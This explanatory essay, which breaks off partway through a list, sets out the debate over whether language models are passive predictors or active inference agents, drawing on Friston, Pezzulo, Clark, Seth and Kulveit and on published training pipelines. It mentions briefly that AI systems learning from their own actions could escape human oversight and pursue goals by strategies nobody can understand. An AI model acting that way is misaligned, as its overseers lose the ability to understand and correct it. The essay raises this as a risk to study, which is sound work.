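# Are language models passive predictors or atypical active inference agents?

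## Active inference and the training of a language model

According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an organism reduces its prediction errors both by revising its beliefs and by acting to change what it senses. Some of the theory's leading proponents, including Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues in *Generating meaning* (2024), argue that language models lack genuine understanding because they learn from records of the world without acting on it and sensing the result. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models do act on the world through the text they produce, and that the effects come back to them slowly, when that text enters later training data.

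### Two ways to reduce a prediction error

Active inference, whose best-known author is the University College London neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that the brain constantly predicts what each sensory receptor will register. The signal passed inward is mainly the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and what the receptor registers. In an older account of vision, the signal from the retina travels inward layer by layer until the brain arrives at something abstract such as "cup". Jan Kulveit told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that the predictive account of perception is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. The claim that the same mechanism also produces action is more contested, and the dispute over language models depends on it.

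The forecasts come from a generative model, a learned statistical model of how observations arise. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) describes its two components. The prior assigns a probability to each hidden state of the world before any evidence comes in, and the likelihood assigns a probability to each observation given a hidden state. In an example from *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), a spider senses a vibration in its web, and the hidden state is the fly that causes it.

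Together the two components yield a probability p(o) for any observation o, and that probability defines surprise:

surprise = −log p(o)

With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An observation that the model treated as certain has zero surprise, one with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprise here measures improbability, not a feeling. Being out of water is a surprising state for a fish because living fish are almost never in it. Surprise usually can't be computed exactly, because that requires a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. In the theory, organisms therefore minimise variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprise.

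Kulveit illustrates the two ways to reduce error with a cup of tea. A person expects to be holding one, but their hand is empty. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the person's model gave a probability of 0.9 to feeling a cup and 0.1 to feeling nothing. The surprise of the empty hand is then −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. The person can give up the belief, so that the model now assigns 0.9 to an empty hand, or keep the belief and pick up the cup. Either way, the surprise of what the person feels next is about 0.15 bits, so the two outcomes are equally good by this measure.

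Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish precisely between the roles of belief revision and action. Free energy equals surprise plus a divergence, which measures how far the organism's current beliefs about hidden states are from the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give it. Revising beliefs reduces the divergence but does not change the surprise of the present observation, whereas acting changes the observation and therefore the surprise.

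According to the theory, a belief can also move an arm. The brain predicts the bodily sensations of an arm already reaching, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. In Kulveit's example, a muscle has a predicted contraction of 0.75 and an actual contraction of 0.6, and it tightens until the two match. The theory therefore treats what most textbooks call a motor command as another prediction, which the body can make true by moving.

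Nothing so far determines which way a system will go, and a thirsty person who concluded that there was no tea would have reduced the error and stayed thirsty. The theory's answer is that some expectations do not give way. A human body stays near 37 °C. When its temperature drops, the expectation of 37 °C does not drift down to match, however much cold evidence accumulates, and the error persists until shivering or a coat brings the temperature back. These are prior preferences: expectations that a system does not give up when they fail, so that it acts to make them true. The older literature calls them fixed priors, a name Kulveit regrets, since a prior is normally something that evidence revises. His guess is that evolution fixed only a few, on variables that older control circuits in the body already tracked, and that learning builds the rest on top. Someone who has lived through cold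 weather comes to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors at ten degrees, and on the way out of the door that expectation works as a goal. (For planning, the theory scores courses of action with a related quantity, expected free energy, which takes account of preferred states.)

Filan asked Kulveit why someone who aims to see a hand holding a cup wouldn't just look at a photograph of one. Kulveit replied that a still photograph would clash with the rest of the person's model, and that people do fall for more convincing fakes. In the rubber-hand experiments, an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in plain view while an assistant strokes the subject's real hand out of sight. When the strokes match, subjects begin to treat the rubber hand as their own and react when someone attacks it with a knife. Kulveit granted that sensing and acting differ, but said the difference lies at the body's edge,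 where a muscle can move to fit a prediction and a photoreceptor cannot.

The theory calls that edge a Markov blanket, the set of variables that statistically separates a system's inside from its outside. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside, or the outside about the inside. Kirchhoff and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inward and are not affected by the inside, and active states, which carry influence outward and are not affected by the outside. For a brain, the sensory states are those of the sense organs, and the active states are those of the muscles and other effectors. A living cell also has a blanket, and it ceases to exist as a separate thing when the blanket breaks down.

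This definition is so permissive that it covers a pair of coupled pendulums, as Kirchhoff and colleagues point out. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference from an "adaptive" kind, in which the system can adjust how it is coupled to its surroundings, and they argue that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous. Anyone can draw a Markov blanket around a language model by treating incoming text as the sensory states and outgoing text as the active ones, so doing this settles very little. It is harder to establish whether anything connects the outgoing text to the incoming text, because that depends on how developers build and use these models.

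### From the training corpus to the next model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. Few developers publish their whole training process, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes it for a family of six open models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, is a good example of a language model.

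Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The network starts from initial weights that hold no knowledge, and the training program runs it over a corpus, in this case 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. At each position the program looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Take the words "she poured the", with "tea" as the next token. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 1 bit, and 0.01 about 6.6 bits. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make "tea" more probable in that context, and does the same for the next token at every other position. This loss is surprise as defined above, with the next token as the observation. The calculation doesn't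 use free energy, because the network outputs its probabilities directly and no bound is needed.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that the losses, added up over a document, very nearly equal the number of bits an ideal compression program using the model's predictions would need to store the text. Training a model to predict better therefore also allows text to be stored in smaller files. In practice, losses get quite low. During the first part of mid-training, a continuation of pretraining on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, the average loss of the largest K2 model fell from 0.81 to 0.65. If those figures use natural logarithms, as training code usually does, the loss fell from about 1.2 bits per token to 0.9.

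During pretraining, the model receives text from a corpus and outputs a list of probabilities, which affect only its weights. However badly the model predicted "tea", the next context still contains "tea", because the program takes it from the corpus. The K2 Team describes each token as a label for the context before it, so an error such as "2+2=5" in a document is one wrong label. In terms of the cup example, the model can revise its belief but cannot pick anything up. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) stress in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that models trained this way also cannot choose what to read or ignore. The model is passive in the strict sense that its own behaviour neither selected nor caused its training data.

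The corpus contains more than records of human life. About 10 trillion of the K2 family's pretraining tokens are synthetic, produced by pipelines that generate worked mathematics, programming tasks and rewritten documents. Mid-training adds agent trajectories, which are step-by-step logs of software using tools to carry out a task. The model is therefore trained on a good deal of text about acting before it takes any action itself.

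Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on a smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. The model's output still doesn't affect its training data, because the answers already exist. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, the model writes the answers, a second model that stands in for human raters scores them, and the training program shifts the weights towards answers that score well. In the K2 Team's version of reinforcement learning, the model works on tasks by running code in a sandbox, querying a search engine or talking with a simulated user. A verifier then grades the result, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded. Here the model receives tasks and the results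 of its own actions. Those actions determine both what it reads next, such as the page returned by its search query, and how its weights change.

The smaller K2 models were trained partly on data made from their own outputs. Extensive training on long tasks had made them prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the developers collected the looping outputs, built pairs of preferred and rejected continuations from them, and trained the models on those pairs.

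By the definition of a passive model, a model that has gone through reinforcement learning is no longer entirely passive. It is harder to judge how much this training changes the model. Reinforcement learning rewards success at a task rather than accurate prediction, but most of the training time goes to other stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI spent roughly 47 days in pretraining and its follow-up stages, and roughly 9 days in post-training, which included reinforcement learning. For the largest K2 model, post-training took 13.3 days, of which reinforcement learning took 4.7. Training time is a crude guide to what shapes a model's behaviour, though, because a short final stage can have a disproportionately large effect.

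Once a language model is deployed, its weights usually stop changing. It receives prompts, documents and tool results, and it produces answers, code and commands. Each token it produces joins the context for the next, so its output does return as input within a conversation. Its output also has effects outside the conversation, when people follow its advice, run its code or post its prose. But unlike an animal, which learns throughout its life, a model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from the results of its actions.

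A model's successor may learn from the model's deployment. According to *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026), a guide to opting out, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect users' conversations to improve their responses. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Text that a model wrote can also reach the public web, where a developer may collect it for a later training corpus. This is the first stage at which what a model did in the world can affect later training, but the network that learns from it may be a different one. The K2 Team built on the text corpus of its previous model, K2-V2, but trained the new networks from initial weights. A lineage is a series of models in which one developer trains each model partly on data that earlier ones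 affected.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, an engineering paper from 2026, defines a closed perception–action loop as one in which actions alter the environment and the environment then generates new sensory input. The paper is about robots, which it distinguishes from "offline" AI systems that have no embodied interaction with their surroundings. Language models don't fit neatly into either category. During reinforcement learning, they act in a small artificial environment and quickly receive the results. In deployment, they act on the real world with fixed weights, and the consequences reach later models in the same lineage only after a delay, through training data that also contains everything else people and machines have written. Is this a closed perception–action loop? If it is, or if developers shorten the delay until it is, how would closing the loop change the models,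 and would it lead them to make the world more predictable?

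## The case that language models are passive

Researchers who call language models passive focus mostly on how the models acquired their knowledge, a process in which they see very little action. *Generating meaning*, by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, the philosopher Andy Clark and Karl Friston, makes the central claim. Brains and generative AI systems both learn generative models, but a brain uses its model to keep a body alive, so the model has to capture how the organism's own actions change what it senses. Every action also tests the model, and the paper argues that this constant testing is essential to genuine understanding.

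Members of the group have also made the case in other pieces, which mix at least four arguments. These arguments rest on different premises, and any one of them could fail without undermining the others.

### What "passive" means

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) call training passive when other people select and curate the data and the learner doesn't gather its own. They are discussing robots, particularly systems that combine images, language and actions in one network. Developers often build these systems on top of a pretrained language model. The definition allows for a later stage in which the system interacts with its surroundings or with people. That stage is typically much shorter than pretraining, so they call the whole regime "predominantly passive".

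A model can be passive in this sense and still act. Clark (2024), in the TIME essay *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, made the stronger claim that text-predicting AIs have no practical abilities to intervene on the world, and so no way to test their own model of it. A model that runs code in a sandbox and reads the error messages is a counterexample to Clark's claim, but not to the 2026 definition, which concerns where the training data came from and how long each stage lasted.

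The definition also makes passivity a matter of degree. Interactive training took up only a small part of Olmo 3's schedule. If a developer reversed the proportions, the model would no longer be predominantly passive, even with the same network design.

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that learning a great deal from lessons and books does not make people passive like language models, because a child watching a teacher is still learning in a social setting where people have goals. Even looking involves action, since an eye movement typically comes before each new sensation.

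### Cause and correlation

Clark gives the example of his cat, which he usually sees along with the furniture in his apartment, though neither causes the other to appear. When he treads on the cat's tail, however, he causes the wailing and scratching that follow.

A record of what appeared together can't always show why. A cat and a sofa would appear together whether the cat somehow produced the sofa or both just happened to be in the same apartment. Carrying the cat into the garden shows that the cat doesn't produce the sofa, because the sofa stays behind. An observer learns the probability of a sofa given that a cat is in view, which is high. Someone who moves the cat learns the probability of a sofa after putting a cat somewhere, which is low in the garden. The second probability is the one that helps in choosing what to do.

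The argument starts from the premise that a creature choosing between actions needs to know what each would cause. It learns this by acting and sensing the result. A language model never acts during pretraining, so it learns about causes only second-hand and cannot check what it learns.

Clark thinks it is too hasty to call ChatGPT a mere model of human writing, because words already describe looks, tastes, sounds and much else. The training corpus also contains sentences such as "Andy trod on his cat's tail" along with accounts of what tends to happen next, so he doesn't conclude that text leaves a model ignorant of causes. He calls this record a "verbal fossil trail" of human action, and compares the model to someone who has a library of all past experiments but can't run one.

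That comparison limits what the argument can establish. A library of experiments is full of causal information because the experimenters intervened, and a reader can learn from their reports that treading on a cat's tail leads to scratches. But the reader can't check a doubtful report or answer a question nobody has tested. This seems right for pretraining. Clark also suggests a stronger claim, that only intervention anchors knowledge to the world it describes. A person who has learned by acting could then truly understand a sentence about a cat scratching someone, and a text predictor couldn't. Clark offers this as plausible, whereas *Generating meaning* treats intervention as essential. The library comparison doesn't establish the stronger claim. How much a model can learn about causes from text is partly an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments on it.

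Animals also act to gain information. In the 2026 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues describe a "meta" model that estimates how much an animal stands to learn from a situation (the expected information gain) and shifts the animal between exploring and using what it already knows. They give a central role to the brain's noradrenaline system, which raises arousal and speeds up learning in exploratory states. Pretraining has no comparable mechanism. A high loss on a token changes the weights, but it doesn't make the model look for a document that would resolve its uncertainty.

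In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo and colleagues concede that agency might turn out to be unnecessary for learning. A large and varied enough dataset could cover every contingency that matters, and a passive learner might then arrive at a perfectly good model. They counter that a learner restricted to human data may be unable to get past what people know and have expressed. But this limit applies only to a learner that never gets results from its own attempts, and models that practise on tasks with a verifier do get such results.

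### Language before or after a world model

Suppose someone tells a robot, "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". The robot has to work out where the cup is, whether it can reach it, how to grip it, what the speaker wants and what would happen if the cup broke. Pezzulo and colleagues say this requires a world model, which they define as a set of hidden states of the environment and a transition model. The transition model predicts how those states will change, both on their own and in response to the agent's actions.

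A child has usually handled things that break before learning the word "fragile", so the child already knows how to deal with what the word describes. Conversation also builds on earlier abilities, such as taking turns and recognising what another person intends. Robot developers often work in the reverse order. They start with a network that has learned the word from text, then train it to connect the word with images and movements.

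According to this argument, human words get their meaning from models of the physical and social world that people acquire by interacting with it before they can speak. Current AI systems acquire language first and use it as the frame for everything else. Their words therefore lack this support, and their developers face a problem of grounding (connecting words to what they are about) that living things don't face in the same way. If the argument works for robots, it should apply more strongly to a model trained only on text, which never receives images or movements.

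Much of the evidence comes from the brain's navigation system. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus typically fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Some of this activity appears before the animal has ever navigated, which suggests that the system starts out with much of its structure and that movement then aligns it with the surroundings.

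The same circuits seem to serve more abstract tasks. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a sound whose pitch kept changing, and had to let go when it reached a target frequency. Cells of the kind that mark places also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular various fictional characters were, then made social inferences about them. Each inference amounted to a move across a two-dimensional map of these traits. Activity in the entorhinal cortex varied with the direction of the move, peaking every 60 degrees, as expected from a hexagonal grid. Pezzulo and colleagues take such findings to suggest that conceptual thought partly reuses the brain's machinery for navigation.

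This is good evidence about the route that animals took, but the conclusion about AI also assumes that no other route leads to the same place. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners might converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. It also suggests that language comes first in AI partly for practical reasons, since text is compact, plentiful and takes little computation to process on existing hardware. A developer with different hardware might have started elsewhere, but that doesn't tell us whether starting with text can lead to the same place.

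### Predictions that matter to the predictor

Some of a brain's predictions are about its own body. People feel thirsty before they are dangerously short of water, which prompts them to drink in time. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation allostasis. It ranges from automatic responses, such as sweating, to actions that take some planning, such as buying an umbrella. Active inference treats these as cases of prior preferences.

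Pezzulo and colleagues argue that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies, so their models of the world always include what is good or bad for them. In the 2026 paper, they contrast this with AI systems, whose goals come late and from outside, usually as a reward function that a developer wrote.

One argument is that an outcome can matter to a system only if the system has something of its own at stake. Organisms have such a stake because they die if certain variables leave a narrow range. A language model has no such variables to regulate, so nothing it predicts matters to it, even if it matters to the people using it.

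Organisms didn't choose their goals either. No one chose what temperature a human body should keep, for example. But the stakes still differ, because a person whose body temperature keeps going wrong will die, whereas a network that keeps getting tokens wrong receives slightly different weights. The first premise is more doubtful. It amounts to the claim that caring about anything depends on a risk to one's own existence, and someone who thinks stable preferences are enough for caring will reject it. Experiments on what models can learn won't settle that disagreement.

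Unlike Clark's example of the cat, the argument doesn't depend on the action-perception loop, because a model could run experiments, learn exactly what its outputs cause, and still have no needs.

### Telling one's own effects from the world's

When people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to move. Part of the usual explanation is that the brain sends its sensory systems a copy of the motor command, or a prediction of what the movement will feel or look like. The brain uses this signal, called corollary discharge or efference copy, to cancel the input that its own movement produced, and what remains is more likely to come from outside. Pezzulo and colleagues note that even fairly simple animals have circuits for this, and that when the mechanism goes wrong in people, they may fail to recognise their own part in an outcome or believe they caused events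 they didn't.

*Shared worlds, shared minds* builds an account of agency on this. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, a system is an agent when it registers an action as its own. To do that, it needs a boundary between itself and everything else. Signals that mark its own effects are a basic way to draw that boundary. A model in pretraining causes none of its input, so it has no effects to mark and no occasion to learn the distinction between self and world that agency depends on.

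This description of pretraining is hard to dispute, but it fits a deployed model less well. A chat's format labels the model's own turns, which provides some of the information that a corollary discharge provides in a brain. Text that has left the conversation usually has no such label. If a model's answer is posted on a website and then added to a training corpus, the next model is trained on it as just another document. A feedback loop could therefore exist without the later model being able to identify which of its training data came from earlier models.

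### What would begin to close the loop

Clark asks in his essay whether future AIs might send responses out into the world and observe their effects. He notes that algorithms in advertising, political campaigning and social media already do something a bit like this when they put out ads or posts and adjust their later behaviour to the reactions of buyers and voters. If more powerful AIs did the same, he writes, they would begin to replace their "second-hand" view of the human world with something closer to the grasp that active beings have of theirs.

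Clark concedes a good deal here, since an advertising algorithm has no limbs and no senses in the ordinary meaning. It puts out content, measures clicks and changes what it does next, and Clark counts that as a start. Pezzulo and colleagues say much the same about systems without bodies, using the example of a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice helps them. For both, the important thing is that a system acts, registers the effect and adjusts.

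Reinforcement learning already has the form Clark describes, within the limited environment of a sandbox or a search tool. A deployed model has only part of it, because its weights are fixed. Clark also describes a single system that both acts and adjusts. He doesn't consider the case in which one model acts and its successor adjusts.

Clark thinks an AI would still lack several things even if the loop were closed. It would have no internal bodily states to predict and protect. It would also lack the shared practices of science, art and culture through which people test their ideas on one another, and it wouldn't be what he calls a "knowing knower", a being that thinks of itself as having knowledge and beliefs. He says that nothing in AIs' present situation drives them to acquire these things, but he doesn't regard any of them as obviously out of reach.

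Pezzulo and colleagues see risks both in closing the loop and in sticking with passive training. Systems that learn from their own experience give people fewer chances to oversee them, and may pursue their goals by strategies that nobody can understand. With passive training, people might simplify homes, factories and roads to suit machines that can't cope with disorder. They favour exploring a middle course in which AI systems learn alongside people, much as a footballer learns to pass by playing with others who are ready to receive the ball, but say it isn't yet clear whether this is feasible.

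### Why a closed loop might still not be enough

A stricter version of the view holds that a system could act on the world, sense the results, learn from them, and still have no understanding of its own. The word "mind" tends to run together meaning, agency and consciousness. A system's states have meaning for it if they matter from its own point of view. It has agency if it acts for goals that are its own. It is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it. The arguments about causes and about the order of learning are mainly about meaning, and the one about self and world is mainly about agency. The argument from bodily needs bears on both. None of the four is about consciousness, although active inference researchers often speak of "sentient behaviour". *Shared worlds, shared minds* uses that phrase for the capacity to infer the state of the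 world and act on it with purpose, and leaves open whether the system feels anything.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, start from the old complaint that the information computers process means something to their users but nothing to the computers themselves. A correlation between a system's states and the world isn't enough to give those states meaning for the system. The system also needs a point of view from which some things are relevant and others aren't, and an organism, they argue, has one because of how it is organised.

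They describe that organisation with two terms from enactive cognitive science, a school that treats mind as continuous with life. A system is autonomous when its processes form a closed network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other, and the whole would break down without this mutual support. It is adaptive when it can also detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and change how it interacts with its surroundings in time to prevent it. Events are good or bad for such a system whether or not anyone is watching. The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison.

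Kiverstein and colleagues return to the coupled pendulums of "mere" active inference to show why a loop alone is not enough. The two pendulums hang from one beam. Each shakes the beam, which pushes the other, and in time they swing together. Influence runs continuously in both directions, and the mathematics of active inference can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion. But neither pendulum can do anything about the coupling, and nothing is at stake for either.

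Adaptive active inference requires a system to choose between courses of action by their expected free energy. Leaving out the technical detail, this is

expected free energy = −(instrumental value + epistemic value)

A plan has high instrumental value when it is expected to lead to observations the system prefers, and high epistemic value when it is expected to teach the system something about the hidden state of the world. The plan with the lowest expected free energy offers the best combination of the two. Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and colleagues, that could run straight ahead or tumble into a new direction. It tumbled while it had more to gain from learning about its surroundings, and switched to running once it expected running to take it to food.

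By this standard, it would prove very little if a language model's text ended up in a later training corpus. One would also have to show that the system chooses its outputs to bring about states it prefers, and that its continued organisation depends on the results. At present, the system keeps running because engineers maintain the servers for their own reasons.

Even so, Kiverstein and colleagues are hopeful about artificial agents. They don't think a machine needs a metabolism, because habits have some of the same structure. A morning coffee habit lasts only if the person keeps drinking coffee, and it shapes what they notice and want, whether or not it benefits the body. A robot with self-sustaining habits might likewise acquire norms of its own. They don't discuss whether a pattern of behaviour made entirely of text could count as such a habit. Their definition doesn't obviously rule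 it out, although they write throughout about bodies that move and sense.

They also report objections to their own proposal. The simulated bacterium may be only a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and real autonomy may require a material body that exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. Tom Froese, one of the three authors, had argued similarly in earlier work with Taguchi that an organism exists because of what it does, and that no simulated agent brings about its own existence in that way.

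Aguilera and colleagues raise a separate, mathematical objection. They argue that the equations behind active inference hold only for systems that interact symmetrically with their environment, whereas an adaptive creature influences its own coupling to the world in a way that the world doesn't reciprocate. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealisations, which a real system can violate for a time while conforming to them on average. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, it would matter less whether a language model qualifies as an active inference agent, because the label wouldn't distinguish systems that have a point of view from those that don't.

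### Life and consciousness

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for general readers, the University of Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is mainly about doing, from consciousness, which is mostly about being. He is willing to grant AI systems some kind of intelligence because they plainly do things. He thinks people also credit language models with consciousness largely because the models use language. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a rather similar system underneath, but as far as he knows, nobody has called it conscious.

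Seth's own position is biological naturalism, the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He presents it most fully in the article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, and much of his argument uses the same theory as the case for passivity. Seth holds that what a person consciously perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they serve more to control it than to describe it. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience mostly presents objects in space.

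The regulation extends down to individual neurons. Each neuron keeps itself alive and rebuilds its own parts, and some apparently fire to clear away their own metabolic waste. Seth argues that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is, the way a program can be separated from the computer that runs it. There is therefore little reason to expect that copying the brain's computation would copy the experience, just as simulating a rainstorm in great detail doesn't make anything inside the computer wet.

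If Seth is right, feeding the effects of a language model's text back to it, however quickly and completely, wouldn't make it conscious, because it still wouldn't be alive. But he says his case isn't watertight and may be entirely wrong. He also accepts that if the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body in a virtual environment should be enough too.

Seth's view of agency is closer to that of Kiverstein and colleagues. He acknowledges that developers increasingly use language models to carry out tasks in virtual environments. But he suggests that such systems may be limited to a weak form of agency, in which their goals come from outside and an observer attributes agency to them, whereas an organism's goals typically arise within it. He treats understanding as a further question, and raises the possibility that it requires a body and an environment, regardless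 of what is true of consciousness.

Researchers can grow small pieces of brain tissue, called cerebral organoids, which typically have no body and no surroundings to act on. Seth regards them as an interesting test case because they are alive and might conceivably be conscious without any action-perception loop through an outside world.

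## The case that language models are atypical active inference agents

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Pezzulo and colleagues that a model in pretraining reads text it did nothing to produce, but they disagree about how much this matters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a language model already has most of the parts of an active inference agent but lacks quick feedback from what it does to what it learns. Such feedback is a matter of degree, and they think the difference that Pezzulo and colleagues describe may mostly disappear as developers speed up the feedback.

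Much of the argument first appeared in April 2023 in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas. The post calls the claim that models act on the world "borderline obvious", expresses moderate confidence that the feedback loop is closing, and labels its account of the consequences speculative. Kulveit told Filan that he also had a practical worry, because some AI safety researchers had begun to build proposals on the assumption that language models only predict or simulate. He thinks a purely predictive system is unstable and expects it to turn gradually into something more like an agent once its outputs begin to feed back into its learning.

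### Two vocabularies for one kind of learning

On the "simulators" view, popular among AI alignment researchers, a language model has learned to simulate the processes that produce text. For instance, it can continue a courtroom transcript by writing lines for the judge and the witnesses without being any of them. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* restates this view in terms from neuroscience, with the simulator as a generative model, the training loss as prediction error, and the next token as sensory input. Researchers in both fields have also described the learning as approximate Bayesian inference. Active inference doesn't specify what a generative model has to be made of, so it doesn't rule out a neural network on a server.

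In this translation, training is a kind of perception, although the model's input is very odd. The post adapts Plato's image of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall, comparing a language model to a listener in a second cave who hears only the prisoners' conversations. Kulveit and colleagues add that the conversation jumps every few minutes to other speakers in another year and setting. If the listener hears that a woman drew her sword and shouted that heretics must die, this could be a realistic account of the Middle Ages, a fantasy tale or a description of someone playing a video game. A good predictor has to keep all these possibilities open.

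A human brain in that position would find fictional worlds about as real as current events. Kulveit and colleagues use this to explain some hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. They expect a system without a fixed standpoint in time or place to produce them. They suggest that developers could reduce hallucinations by presenting training documents in a more orderly way, with more stable context, but they don't test this.

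A deployed model also has trouble keeping track of what it wrote itself. In Kulveit's example, a model invents an expert. The name enters the context, where it looks like any other input, and the model carries on as if the expert existed. People with delusions of control have a somewhat similar problem and may feel that someone else is moving their hands. Kulveit regards the resemblance as very weak evidence that brains and language models are fundamentally alike. The turn labels in chat formats should help, though they don't mark which of the model's earlier statements were true.

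### How a text predictor acts

Kulveit and colleagues treat a model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket. They list four paths by which those outputs change the world, and with it the text that a later model may read:

- People put the model's text directly on web pages.
- Users ask an assistant for a plan and carry it out.
- Other software takes the model's text as input, as when a developer uses a model to connect programs that were not built to work together.
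- People learn a concept from the model and then think about things differently.

The forum post adds that widespread use of language models in education could lead much of humanity to adopt the same set of concepts. On this account, every token in a conversation is a tiny action, and together these actions change the text that exists in the world. Machine-learning researchers had already studied some of these effects as feedback loops that amplify bias, or as performative prediction, where using a prediction changes what is predicted. Kulveit and colleagues propose treating all these effects as actions in the active inference sense.

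Having effects isn't enough to make something an agent. A cookbook also contains plans that people carry out, and it changes how they think about cooking. But unlike a cookbook, a language model produces output that depends on its current internal state, which depends on the text it has just received. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) describes a minimal form of agency as having active states that depend on internal ones. A language model meets that condition, but a thermostat does too, so the condition supports only a modest conclusion.

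To address whether a system needs a body to act, Kulveit and colleagues adopt a distinction from Simon McGregor's *Is ChatGPT Really Disembodied?* (2023). A system can be embodied by having a tangible body or by being physically situated, meaning that it interacts physically with some part of the universe. Language models lack a tangible body but are physically situated, because they run on hardware and their outputs reach people and machines.

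Being physically situated is a very weak requirement, since every working device meets it. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, uses a much stronger one. He calls chatbots disembodied because they don't interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatial world, through a body located in one place, alongside others who have such bodies. McGregor and Shanahan can both be right because they describe different properties. Whether language models act depends on which of these properties action requires.

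Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in an abstract space such as language, which supports Kulveit and colleagues. But Beaulieu and Kriegman also think embodiment should mean continually negotiating what the body does, how it is built and whether it holds together, rather than merely having a body or moving it. A language model does not do this, so their account weakens the idea that action requires limbs but does not refute the argument from bodily needs.

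Others have looked for a substitute body. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that ChatGPT has no physical sensors or actuators for changing what it senses, and proposes the training corpus as a different kind of body. *But aren’t the Chatbots already embodied?*, a blog post from the Donders Institute, a Dutch neuroscience institute, suggests that chatbots act through their users' bodies in a loop that is slower but just as real. The comparison is loose because users, unlike muscles, can read a chatbot's plan and ignore it. A command that a model sends straight to a computer works much more like a movement, because nobody has to agree to it first.

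### The slow return

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues observed that developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and that a deployed model's effects mostly didn't influence the next base model's training. Animals, by contrast, constantly perceive and act, and learn as they do.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* argues that many feedback loops are really chains, which supports treating the difference between language models and more typical agents as one of degree. When a person moves a hand, a very slightly different brain sees it in its new place a moment later. We call this a closed loop because the brain has hardly changed in between. A model and its successor differ much more, and whether they count as one system is a separate question. The post also notes that the same network can be part of a closed or an open loop, depending on what happens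 to its text afterwards, so closure isn't a property of the AI itself.

Filan objected that the loop seems closed already, since a model reads its own output within a conversation. Alec Tschantz, an active inference researcher, similarly suggests treating the context window, the text a model can read at one time, as the place where it both senses and acts. Its environment is then whatever else writes there, such as a human user. He grants that this is unusual, because an animal changes its surroundings to change what it senses, whereas a model writes directly into its own input. But a model that asks the user a question acts in the usual way, since it changes its surroundings and then receives the answer.

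Kulveit told Filan that the loop is "sort of" closed while a model runs, but that by default the model retains nothing from it afterward, like a person with only short-term memory. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where there is no loop. Kulveit guessed that a system trained mainly by perception would have difficulty learning good causal models later. This concedes a good deal to Clark, who bases his argument about cause and correlation on the same concern.

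Kulveit and colleagues also discuss web search, and training environments in which a model's actions affect its reward. They call these minimal versions of a loop, because what the model does in deployment still doesn't affect later training. They expected that to change in three ways, which they list from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. People publish a model's outputs on the internet, and the developer doesn't filter them out of the data for the next model.
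2. The developer collects users' conversations with a model and fine-tunes future versions on them.
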